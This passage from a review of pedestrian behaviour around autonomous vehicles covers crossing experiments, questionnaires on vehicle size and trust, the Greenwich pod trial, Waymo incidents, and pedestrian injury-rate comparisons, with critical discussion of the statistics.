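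That figure is probably too high. Each person's bias is estimated from only eight ratings, and the typical error in one person's comfort estimate (3.16 points) is almost as large as the observed spread between people (3.84 points). Removing the error leaves a true spread of about √(3.84² − 3.16²) = 2.2 points, or 1.9 seconds. If the biases follow a bell curve, the 3.7 seconds falls to about 2.4, and the neutral group grows to nearly 40%.

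Gill and colleagues recommend that AVs leave at least 0.4 seconds more than human drivers do. This goes beyond the evidence as a design rule, because the participants were judging strangers who had already crossed safely and did not have to decide whether to step out themselves.

### A lorry described in words

In *Pedestrian Profiling Based on Road Crossing Decisions*, Shahi and colleagues (2025) asked 281 people, 243 in the UK and 38 in Australia, how they cross roads. The online questionnaire was run from Coventry and Deakin universities. Each respondent read 16 short scenarios in which an AV approached at a constant 30 mph on a road with no marked crossing. The AV was 40 or 80 metres away (3 or 6 seconds at that speed), travelling uphill or downhill, in sun or rain, and was either a small car or a lorry. The paper calls the difference between car and lorry "AV type". No scenario had a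 human driver for comparison.

Respondents marked a scale from "definitely not cross" (1) to "definitely cross" (20). These are the averages, calculated from the results that Shahi and colleagues give for three groups of respondents:

| Factor | More willing | Less willing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 80 m: 11.4 | 40 m: 7.4 | 4.0 |
| Road gradient | Uphill: 10.3 | Downhill: 8.6 | 1.7 |
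| Weather | Sunny: 10.0 | Rainy: 8.9 | 1.1 |
| Vehicle | Small car: 9.7 | Lorry: 9.1 | 0.6 |

All four effects are statistically significant. If willingness rises evenly with distance, replacing the small car with a lorry has the same effect as moving the vehicle 6 metres (just under half a second) closer. The safety margins that Kadali and Vedagiri measured in front of trucks and cars in India differed by about the same amount.

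Respondents to this questionnaire read the word "lorry" and saw at most a still picture. Their extra caution must therefore have come largely from their beliefs about lorries, although Shahi and colleagues attribute it to looming, the growth of a vehicle's image as it approaches. The respondents' caution is some of the better evidence that size affects people through expectation or fear as well as through looming. It does not show how much expectation or fear contributes on a street, where the image grows too.

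As the researchers predicted, people were more willing to cross when the AV was driving uphill towards them than when it was coming downhill. Its speed was the same in both directions, so they had just as much time to cross in either case. In a Coventry University announcement (2025), co-author William Payre attributes the caution about hills to people's own experience of roads rather than to the automation.

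The paper also recommends that AVs start slowing down as far from the pedestrian as possible. The experiments on braking support slowing down early, but this questionnaire shows only that people prefer a longer gap, because none of its vehicles braked.

### Three pedestrian profiles

Shahi and colleagues then used a clustering algorithm to sort respondents by their 16 answers. It produced three groups:

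| Profile | People | Average willingness | Small car | Lorry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse | 52 | 5.0 | 5.6 | 4.3 |
| Indecisive | 202 | 9.9 | 10.2 | 9.6 |
| Resolute | 27 | 14.4 | 14.3 | 14.6 |

The risk-averse group reacted most to the lorry. The resolute group was willing to cross in front of almost any vehicle and was slightly more willing when it was a lorry, though with 27 people that difference means little.

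"Indecisive" is a misleading name for the middle group, which makes up 72% of the sample. Moving the AV from 40 to 80 metres away raised their willingness to cross by 4.3 points, compared with 3.7 in the risk-averse group. People who cross when the gap is long and wait when it is short are making sensible decisions. The algorithm would have produced three groups even if caution varied smoothly across respondents, so the profiles may not be distinct kinds of pedestrian.

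The personality findings are weaker still. Respondents also completed questionnaires about their personality and their behaviour as pedestrians, and Shahi and colleagues report that resolute people ranked highest on aggression. But the average answer to "I have gotten angry with a driver and hit their vehicle" was 5.9 on a scale where 6 is supposed to mean "always". Unless nearly everyone in the sample regularly hits cars, the scoring of that item is reversed, and resolute people may have been the least aggressive. The items on positive behaviour had an internal consistency of 0.26, where researchers usually want at least 0.7, so they hardly measured a single trait. These findings are too weak to justify adapting an AV's driving to personality profiles, which the university's announcement suggests doing.

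### What people ask of a driverless car

Schwartz and Gronier held online discussions with two groups of seven French speakers. This let participants raise their own concerns, whereas a questionnaire limits them to what the researchers thought to include. The discussions took place in April 2021, but the paper appeared in December 2025.

Participants wanted an AV to slow down progressively, to show that it had detected them, and to stop far enough away for them to feel safe. This agrees with the simulator results on early braking and stopping distance. Participants also wanted AVs to let pedestrians cross anywhere, even where there is no marked crossing.

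Participants agreed that the type of vehicle mattered, but not on which type was most dangerous. Some treated it as a clue to the driver. One would be warier of a big, fast saloon with a young driver, while another had seen parents in minivans drive less carefully than people in large BMWs. Four participants said that the driver's attitude mattered more than the vehicle. After the Seoul experiment, people also rated size as less important than yielding. If pedestrians use a vehicle's type partly to guess what its driver is like, type could influence them less when there is no driver. None of the size experiments separates the effect of these guesses from the effect of size itself.

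The participants had conflicting wishes about displays. They said that if AVs always stopped, a car would need to communicate only when it could not stop. Yet when they voted on 20 designs, all 14 chose a green crossing projected onto the road as safe and easy to understand. The United Nations rule that limits projections to white would not allow this design. Schwartz and Gronier also cite a 2024 test-track study in which most people roughly understood a real self-driving car's signals but did not report feeling significantly safer because of them.

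### Fear of a car that has already stopped

Winter, Rice and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing Pedestrians’ Perceptions and Willingness to Interact with Autonomous Vehicles*, studied the role of emotion. Their five online studies for the US Department of Transportation had 4,819 participants, all recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site that pays people for small tasks. In the first three studies, participants imagined wanting to cross at a junction where a car had stopped at a stop sign. Some read that the car was driverless and others that it had a licensed human driver.

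Americans were less willing to cross in front of the driverless car in all three studies. In the second and third, the type of driver had a medium effect (partial eta squared = 0.08). The car had already stopped, so people can't have doubted that it would brake, but they may have doubted that it would stay stopped. The newspaper reader in the Swedish parking garage had a similar effect even when the car was standing still.

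To find out whether emotion explained the difference, Winter and colleagues used mediation analysis, which splits an effect into two steps. The first is how much the word "driverless" raises fear (*a*), and the second is how much willingness changes with each point of fear when the type of driver is held constant (*b*). The part of the effect that passes through fear is then:

indirect effect = a × b

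In the third study, participants rated how strongly they felt like each of six faces showing basic emotions. The indirect effect through fear was statistically significant for both men and women. For women, part of the effect also passed through happiness, which was higher with a human driver. The fear result is consistent with fear making people less willing to cross, but does not prove it, because people gave both ratings in one sitting and someone who had decided not to cross might report more fear to match.

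In the fourth study, the stopped driverless car had a small or large display that showed red, green or text. Only people who saw the large text were more willing to cross than people who saw no display. Clear text is persuasive, but the two-lane experiment with "Walk" signs showed that people find instructions useful even when the instructions mislead them.

The fifth study tested 14 possible predictors of willingness and kept seven in the final equation. People were more willing if driverless cars seemed familiar and fun to them, and less willing if they felt fear or were wary of new technology. The equation accounted for 64% of the variation in one sample, and its predictions correlated at 0.76 with the answers of a second, both high figures for a survey. However, everyone saw the same stopped car with the same sign, so the variation could come only from differences between people, and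 the result does not mean that emotion matters more than what the car does.

### What trust questions measure

Answers about trust can also reflect a general opinion of technology. *Development of a measurement instrument* (2024) presents a scale for pedestrians' initial trust in AVs. One of its seven components is a person's general tendency to trust, and others concern morality, such as whether AVs respect authority or cause harm. Two people could therefore have the same total score but quite different expectations about whether a car will stop. Zhou, Wang and colleagues found many of the scale's themes when they interviewed 36 people after virtual-reality scenarios.

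This may help explain why trust predicts crossing in some studies and not others. In *Predicting pedestrians' intention to cross the road in front of automated vehicles* (2022), a questionnaire study of risky situations, people with more trust had stronger intentions to cross. In the truck-platoon experiment, trust was only weakly and indirectly linked to the gaps people accepted.

Ratings may be more informative when people have just encountered the particular car they are rating. In *Pedestrian Trust in Automated Vehicles*, a virtual-reality study from 2019, 30 people encountered AVs that drove defensively, normally or aggressively, at crossings with and without signals. Their trust correlated strongly with where they looked, how close they came to a collision and how long they spent jaywalking. The cars' driving style could explain part of that correlation, because an aggressive AV can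 both lower trust and change how people cross.

The wording of a scenario can reverse the result. In Winter and colleagues' study, Americans were less willing to cross in front of a driverless car, but *Predicting pedestrians' intention to cross the road in front of automated vehicles* found that respondents intended more strongly to cross in front of automated vehicles than human-driven ones in some situations. People imagining a stop sign may want a nod from the driver, while people imagining a risky crossing may expect the machine to always brake. Expecting the car to always brake is more dangerous, because stopping for someone who steps out late depends on the car's brakes as well as its software.

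### Age, gender and country

Women in the American studies were less willing to cross than men, whether or not the car had a driver. Winter and colleagues describe American women as particularly unwilling to cross in front of a driverless car, but none of their first three studies found that the absence of a driver affected women significantly more than men. In British Columbia, men were more enthusiastic about self-driving cars, yet they rated the crossings more harshly when the car was labelled self-driving. Gill and colleagues suggest that men may overstate their enthusiasm or hold the technology to a higher standard. A survey about feelings towards AVs can therefore show a different gender gap from one about specific crossings. Shahi and colleagues found no significant gender difference in crossing intentions.

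Older people in British Columbia were more anxious about self-driving cars, but their ratings of the crossings were not significantly more biased. *Exploring the Influence of Digital Competence on Older Pedestrians' Engagement* examines how skill with digital technology relates to attitudes to AVs among 750 people aged 60 and over in Wuhan. Age alone is a crude measure if that skill varies widely among older people.

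Indian participants in Winter and colleagues' first study were more willing to cross than Americans, and the absence of a driver made no significant difference to their willingness. This is one comparison between people who do paid tasks online in English, so it is weak evidence about pedestrians on Indian streets. Shahi and colleagues did not compare the UK with Australia because so few of their respondents were Australian.

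### People who live among AVs

Several American surveys reviewed by Gill and colleagues found that people who have encountered AVs tend to consider them safer. Some of that research comes from cities where companies test the cars. In *Public Perceptions of Autonomous Vehicles*, Bedekar (2025) analysed answers from more than 1,200 pedestrians and cyclists in Pittsburgh, one of those cities, and found that they differed clearly between demographic groups. Such surveys can't show that exposure builds trust, because people who already like AVs may be more likely to notice them, remember them and answer questions about them.

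The 33 people who crossed in front of robotaxis in Guangzhou all lived near the test site, inside a commercial robotaxi zone. Chang and colleagues treat participants' trust before the crossings as an impression formed without experience, which is doubtful because they could already have seen the cars in their neighbourhood. Participants who described themselves as less courteous pedestrians, for example in giving way to vehicles, trusted AVs more. General openness to new technology did not significantly predict trust, although a moderate link could easily go undetected in a sample of 33. Questioning the same residents before a robotaxi service opens and a year later, alongside people in a similar district without one, would separate the effect of exposure from their initial attitudes.

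## Driverless cars on public streets

Once AVs are in regular passenger service, researchers can observe how people behave around them, and regulators collect collision reports. Researchers don't control how the cars brake in these encounters, and few records describe the braking, so this evidence is better for learning how encounters end than for identifying which cue determined the outcome.

### Walking around driverless pods

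In 2018, four driverless electric pods ran a trial shuttle service in Greenwich, London, through a space previously used only by pedestrians and cyclists. *Pedestrians' perceived vulnerability and observed behaviours relating to crossing and passing interactions* (Hulse, 2023) reports what 66 people did when they reached an unmarked crossing point as a pod approached, and how another 264 people passed a pod on the same path. Discreetly placed observers recorded each person's behaviour on a checklist. The pods were 1.7 metres wide and 2.1 metres high, had "driverless" written on the body and travelled at about 9 mph. A steward rode inside, but reflections in the windows hid the faces of everyone on board.

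At the crossing point, 32 people crossed in front of the pod, 27 stepped out and then walked round the back of it, and only seven waited. Hulse compares their behaviour with earlier studies of human-driven traffic at unmarked crossing points:

| Behaviour | Around the pods | Around human-driven vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Crossed without waiting | 89% | 60–65% |
| Inattentive, for example looking at a phone | 17% | 42% |
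| Hesitated after stepping out | 15% | 41% stopped, 11% stepped back |
| Changed speed while crossing | 29% | 21–32% |

People look bolder around the pods, but the figures in the second column come from other places with different traffic, and nobody observed human-driven vehicles at the Greenwich junction. A pod at 9 mph is also much easier to walk in front of than a car at 30 mph. Hulse classes any gap of 10 metres or less as unsafe, and 17 of the 32 people who crossed in front accepted one. The pods cover 10 metres in 2.4 seconds, long enough for a pedestrian to walk about 3.4 metres. That is a thin margin, but a working pod could easily have stopped for these pedestrians, because it needs less than 5 metres to stop when braking at a moderate 2 m/s².

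People were more likely to give way when a pod came along the path towards them, with 95% moving aside when it approached head-on and 73% when it came from behind. Hulse suggests that some of those who didn't move for a pod behind them had not noticed the quiet electric vehicle. Without pods around, 54% of people walked in the middle of the path or spread across it. When a pod approached, most moved towards the open recreation area and away from the building-site hoarding on the other side. Hulse interprets this as discomfort, but it could also be ordinary courtesy on a narrow path. People in groups were less likely to move than people on their own.

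Trials elsewhere had different results. Hulse cites a 2019 analysis of video from AV trials in France and Greece, which found no evidence that people changed path or stopped to give the vehicles priority. In a small German study from the same year, people sometimes moved onto the grass to let an AV pass and sometimes refused to move when it came up behind them.

All four Greenwich pods were the same size, so the observations don't show whether people would have given more room to a bus. Studies of robots offer a little evidence on size. *Walking with Robots* (2026), a video study of robots in transit spaces, cites an experiment with a large sweeping robot and a smaller cleaning robot, where both size and movement affected how people moved around them.

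### How often vehicles give way

To calculate a yielding rate, an observer has to count the vehicles that stop as well as those that don't. Researchers have done this for human drivers. At the zebra crossing in the observations that Schwartz and Gronier cite, vehicles gave way in about two-thirds of cases. Hulse collects similar figures for shared spaces, which have few kerbs or markings to separate people from traffic:

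- On a street in New Zealand, Karndacharuk and colleagues (2014) found that vehicles went first in 91% of encounters before the street became a shared space. In the two years afterwards, pedestrians went first in 52% and then 53%.
- In a station car park in Leeds, Uttley and colleagues (2020) found that pedestrians went first in 65% of encounters.
- In a shared street in Ashford, Kent, Moody and Melia (2014) found that pedestrians gave way in 52% of encounters.

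In New Zealand, the same kind of driver on the same street yielded far more often after the layout changed. A robotaxi's yielding rate would therefore mean little without the rate for human drivers at the same crossing.

The public evidence on robotaxis consists largely of complaints. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026), an article on the news site SFist, summarises a CNN investigation that documented hundreds of incidents from government records, lawsuits and social media. In some, Waymos allegedly failed to yield to pedestrians, including schoolchildren, crossing guards and wheelchair users. Waymo replied that the incidents were a tiny fraction of its millions of rides. Both claims can be true, but neither shows how often the cars yield, because complaints leave out the people a car stopped for and most rides include many crossings where nobody was waiting.

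Official crash reports don't include cases where a car drives past someone at a crosswalk without hitting anyone. Arizona lawmakers proposed making companies report near-misses as well, but the bill failed.

In *The Halting Problem*, Brown, Broth and Vinkhuyzen (2023) analysed publicly posted videos of Waymo and Tesla cars. The cars sometimes failed to yield to other road users, and sometimes failed to go when others yielded to them. A pedestrian who waves such a car through may then have to work out why it has not moved.

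### A fall in San Francisco and a collision in Denver

Two incidents on consecutive days in August 2026 show how much the records leave out. On 28 August, a two-year-old girl fell while crossing Sanchez Street in San Francisco with her father. *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that a Waymo that had been waiting at a stop sign began moving into the junction as she stumbled. Her father ran forward with the pushchair and got between her and the car, which stopped about 13 feet (4 metres) away.

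The father believed that his daughter could easily have been killed. Waymo said that the car had detected them both and had stopped before he pushed the pushchair in front of it. They disagree about the order of events, which the car's log should have recorded.

The father's alarm makes sense even if Waymo is right. Participants in the French virtual-reality experiment felt safe when a car stopped 5 metres away, but this car started from a standstill and moved towards a child on the ground. Pedestrians tend to read such a movement as a sign that the car will not give way. The father also said that the car had displayed a signal that it was yielding to pedestrians but, like most parents in his position, he did not wait to see whether it would.

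The car touched nobody, so the incident does not appear in any injury statistics as a pedestrian crash. It was reported to Waymo, the police and the city's complaint line.

The day before, an empty Waymo stopped at a junction in Denver that had no stop sign or marked crosswalk. A driver then hit the car behind the Waymo and pushed it into the Waymo, according to Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* (2026). Waymo said its car had stopped for a pedestrian waiting to cross, who then crossed safely. The two drivers said it had stopped suddenly for no apparent reason, and one told CBS they had seen nobody crossing. Police cited the driver who caused the collision for following too closely. Colorado law requires drivers to yield to pedestrians even at unmarked junctions.

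Both accounts can be true if the pedestrian was still at the kerb. A driver two cars back might not notice someone standing there and would have no reason to expect a stop, so braking that is clear to the pedestrian can surprise the traffic behind. An AV that starts slowing early gives both more time. Experiments with a single car on an empty road can't test this argument for early braking.

Two other collisions reported to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, follow a similar pattern. In one, a Waymo moved off when the light turned green, stopped again for a pedestrian in the crosswalk, and was still stationary when the car behind ran into it. In the other, a Waymo turning right let one pedestrian cross, moved forward briefly, and stopped for another, and an SUV hit it from behind. In both cases the Waymo had just started moving, so the driver behind may have expected it to keep going.

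These reports can't show whether robotaxis attract more rear-end collisions than other cars. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, found that other vehicles ran into the back of driverless Waymos 40% less often per mile than into the back of human-driven vehicles. The estimate rests on 13 collisions, and its confidence interval runs from 65% less often to 3% more often. This result doesn't support the idea that cautious AVs attract rear-end crashes. Waymo's advantage was much larger, at 91%, for crashes in which its cars ran into other vehicles.

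### Pedestrian injuries per mile

The most recent figures come from Waymo, whose cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026 and had been in seven crashes that injured a pedestrian. The company calculates that human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas would have had 93 such crashes, so its cars had 93% fewer.

Seven crashes are too few for a precise estimate. If crashes occur at random, a count of seven is consistent with a long-run average of about 3 to 14 over that distance, which is a reduction of between 84% and 97%. A peer-reviewed 2025 paper, which Waymo summarises, found a similar reduction of 92% over the first 56.7 million miles.

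The larger uncertainty is in the 93 crashes that did not happen. Waymo starts with crashes that the police recorded, and makes two main adjustments. Since NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes never reach the police, the company scales the human figure up:

estimated crashes = recorded crashes ÷ (1 − 0.32) ≈ 1.47 × recorded crashes

Waymo also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because cars encounter more pedestrians per mile downtown than in the suburbs. Both adjustments are reasonable, and both raise the human rate. Waymo acknowledges that underreporting may differ between cities and that no perfect comparison is available.

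Teoh and colleagues read the descriptions of 736 AV crashes from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police, instead of estimating what humans fail to report. Only 22% met this standard. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these reportable crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same urban areas, excluding motorways.

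One of the 64 crashes involved a pedestrian. At the human rate there would have been about four, so Waymo's rate was 76% lower, but the confidence interval runs from 97% lower to 69% higher. If Waymo's cars were as likely as human drivers to hit pedestrians, one crash or none would happen by chance about 8% of the time. Like Waymo's own estimate, this independent estimate is lower than the human rate, but the study is far too small to confirm the size of the difference.

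The two studies' estimates of how often human drivers hit pedestrians also differ by a factor of four. Teoh and colleagues' data contain one police-reported pedestrian crash every 12 million miles, while Waymo's benchmark is one pedestrian injury crash every 2.9 million miles. The correction for underreporting explains less than half of the gap. Most of the rest is probably because Waymo's benchmark is weighted towards busy streets, while Teoh and colleagues used whole urban areas.

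As a rough check, applying the lower human rate to Waymo's full mileage gives about 23 expected crashes instead of 93, and Waymo's seven would then be about 70% fewer. The periods, cities and definitions don't match exactly, and the lower rate probably understates how often human drivers hit pedestrians, because it isn't adjusted for unreported crashes or busier streets. Even so, it is reasonable to conclude that Waymo's cars injure far fewer pedestrians per mile than human drivers do, and to treat 93% as the company's best estimate, not a settled number.

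Pedestrian crash counts also depend on how each study defines a pedestrian crash. Teoh and colleagues count only crashes in which a vehicle touched a pedestrian, so they would class the Denver collision as a rear-end crash. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, which includes collisions that an AV could have done little to prevent. In Dallas, for example, the trade site EVWire reports that a human-driven SUV hit a man and threw him about 9 metres into the lane of a Waymo, which had slowed to about 5 mph. He struck the side of the Waymo and later died in hospital.

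These results apply to one company. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), other American operators report their crashes but not their mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. Safety may differ widely between companies. An Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, and in 2023 a Cruise robotaxi dragged a woman whom another car had knocked into its path. Neither company still runs its own robotaxis.

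Rates per mile also don't measure risk per encounter. A car that encounters 50 pedestrians in a mile has more chances to hit one than a car that encounters two, and neither Waymo nor IIHS counts encounters. Because Waymo's figures combine all its cars, they can't show whether its larger vehicles are more or less dangerous to pedestrians than its smaller ones.

### The chance of being hit and the harm if hit

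Pedestrians in most of the experiments were slightly warier of large vehicles. Whether they are right to be depends on two separate quantities:

risk of death = chance of being hit × chance of dying if hit

A pedestrian hit by a larger vehicle is more likely to die. The economist Justin Tyndall matched US crash records to vehicle dimensions in *The effect of front-end vehicle height on pedestrian death risk* (2024). After accounting for other features of each crash, he estimated that a 10-centimetre increase in front-end height raises a struck pedestrian's risk of death by 22%. A tall front hits an adult in the chest or head instead of the legs.

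IIHS researchers reached a similar conclusion in 2023 from almost 18,000 crashes. Vehicles with bonnets more than 40 inches (102 centimetres) high were about 45% more likely to kill the pedestrian they hit than vehicles with sloping bonnets no higher than 30 inches. Among vehicles of medium height, a blunt, upright front was more dangerous than a sloping one.

Weight matters less than many people assume. If a vehicle of mass *M* hits a pedestrian of mass *m* and carries the person along, their speed just after the impact is:

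speed after impact = vehicle speed × M / (M + m)

A 75-kilogram adult hit by a 1.5-tonne car reaches 95% of the car's speed. The figure is 98% for a 3-tonne pickup and 99% for a 12-tonne bus. Extra mass barely changes the impact because all these vehicles are already much heavier than a person. Heavy vehicles are more dangerous to pedestrians mainly because they also tend to be tall and blunt, and because a person they knock down may go under them.

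The evidence is less clear on whether large vehicles are also more likely to hit people. In an earlier paper, *Pedestrian deaths and large vehicles* (2021), Tyndall compared American cities whose vehicle fleets had changed at different rates. He estimated that about 1,100 fewer pedestrians would have died between 2000 and 2019 if cars had replaced the growth in SUVs. That estimate combines how often vehicles hit pedestrians with how severely they injure them.

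A vehicle's size could affect the chance of a collision partly by limiting what the driver can see. IIHS researchers found in 2022 that SUVs, vans and pickups were more likely than cars to have been turning when they killed someone crossing the road. They suggested that the pillars beside the windscreen may hide pedestrians from the driver. An AV with sensors on its roof and corners need not have this blind spot, so a large AV could be less likely than a large human-driven vehicle to hit someone, but just as harmful if it did.

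A crash in Santa Monica in January 2026 involved both braking and vehicle size. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report from the National Transportation Safety Board, describes how a nine-year-old girl got out of a car in a queue near her school and ran across the road from behind a stopped Chevrolet Suburban, one of the largest SUVs on sale. An empty Waymo travelling at 17 mph braked but hit her, and she reported minor injuries.

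According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car had slowed to under 6 mph when it hit her. Kinetic energy is proportional to the square of speed, so the car had less than one-eighth of the energy it had before braking. Braking could not prevent the collision, but it greatly reduced the harm. The large stationary vehicle also mattered because it hid the girl from the Waymo's sensors and presumably hid the Waymo from her.

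Some extra caution in front of tall vehicles is justified. If a tall vehicle is 45% more likely than a low car to kill a pedestrian it hits, the pedestrian's chance of being hit must be 31% lower for the risk of death to be the same. The experiments and questionnaires suggest that people allow roughly an extra half-second in front of a truck. This makes crossing much safer when the gap is barely long enough, but makes little difference when the vehicle is far away.

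But a vehicle's size is a poor guide to whether it will stop. Even a small car can kill at 50 km/h, so someone deciding whether to step in front of one should judge mostly by its speed and braking rather than by how harmless it looks.

### Will people exploit cautious cars?

If AVs do hit fewer people, pedestrians may take advantage of their caution. The urban planning researcher Adam Millard-Ball made this argument in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018), using the game of chicken, in which two players head towards each other and the one who gives way loses. Pedestrians usually give way to human drivers because they fear the driver may be distracted, drunk or aggressive. An AV that obeys the law and avoids risk removes that fear. Once people learn this, they can step out whenever they like, and AVs will crawl through busy streets.

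A simple calculation shows the logic. Suppose that going first is worth *B* to a pedestrian, being hit costs *C*, and the car fails to stop with probability *q*. Stepping out pays off on average if:

q < B / (B + C)

If being hit is a million times worse than waiting a few seconds, *q* must be below about one in a million for crossing to be worthwhile. A sensible person would not trust an unknown human driver that much, but might trust a machine.

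Personal experience can't justify that much trust, however. Someone who has stepped out in front of 1,000 AVs without a failure can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000. To be equally confident that it is below one in a million, they would need about 3 million safe crossings. Pedestrians would have to rely on the cars' reputation or take more risk than their own experience supports. The experiments on external displays suggest that many would take the risk, because people came to rely on a signal after only a handful of successes.

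Stopping distance also limits how freely pedestrians can step into the road. A car travelling at 40 km/h needs almost 9 metres to stop even when it brakes at 7 m/s², which is close to an emergency stop. At that speed, even an AV designed to yield can't stop in time for someone who steps out 5 metres in front of it. As long as human drivers share the road, pedestrians also have to be sure which kind of car is coming.

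The premise that AVs always yield is also false, as the columnist Geoffrey Fowler found in San Francisco. But if Waymo's cars treat a pedestrian's forward motion as a sign of intent to cross, that gives Millard-Ball's argument some support. Pedestrians who notice this would have a reason to step out sooner, and they would be responding to the car's rules rather than misjudging its safety.

In Greenwich, Hulse tested both halves of the argument that people will feel less vulnerable around AVs and take more risks. In a survey before the trial, 267 people who lived or worked in the borough rated the risk to pedestrians about the same around AVs as around human-driven vehicles. Hulse concludes that people did not take more risks during the trial, citing those who changed course to walk behind the pod, the high rate of moving aside, and the absence of collisions.

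That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. Nearly nine in ten people at the crossing point didn't wait, which Hulse acknowledges as initial boldness. This is consistent with Millard-Ball's prediction, but the pods' slow speed explains it equally well. More importantly, the prediction concerns what people do after they have learned how AVs behave, and the observations covered only five weeks with an unfamiliar vehicle. Hulse accepts that behaviour could change as people gain experience and find that they benefit from taking risks.

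One man in Greenwich did roughly what Millard-Ball predicts. When a pod came up behind him, he deliberately stayed in front and made it follow him slowly, then gestured and shouted at it and let it pass. Of the 264 people observed passing a pod, he was the only one Hulse describes as obstructing it this way. Another man stopped a pod by pressing his face against its window, apparently out of delight.

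*Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (2026) reports a more direct test, in which people competed with an AV for priority. Pedestrians won 57% of the contested encounters and the vehicle won 43%. In about a quarter of these encounters, the pedestrian slowed down immediately. No one was hit, but the researchers had to make three emergency stops.

Pedestrians went first about as often as researchers have recorded with human drivers in shared spaces. They did not walk out every time, even though they were in a supervised experiment. This suggests that a vehicle can keep pedestrians from exploiting it by not always yielding. However, this strategy only works if pedestrians believe the vehicle will keep going, and the emergency stops show that sometimes neither side gives way.

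Waymo's low injury rate doesn't show whether pedestrians have begun to exploit its cars' caution. If people were stepping out in front of the cars and the cars stopped every time, pedestrian injuries would still be rare. Journeys would take longer, braking would be harder and there would perhaps be more collisions from behind, but crash statistics record only the collisions. Complaints that Waymos fail to yield don't count against this possibility either, because people can exploit the cars' caution at some crossings even if the cars fail to yield at others. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that the company is deploying cars to 15 US cities, so many more people will soon have the chance to learn when its cars will stop for them.

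On the Greenwich path, pedestrians gave way more often than the pods did. Hulse points out that stepping aside for one pod makes little difference, but doing so repeatedly could make a walk noticeably slower. Some people might then choose to ride in the pods instead, and lose the exercise.
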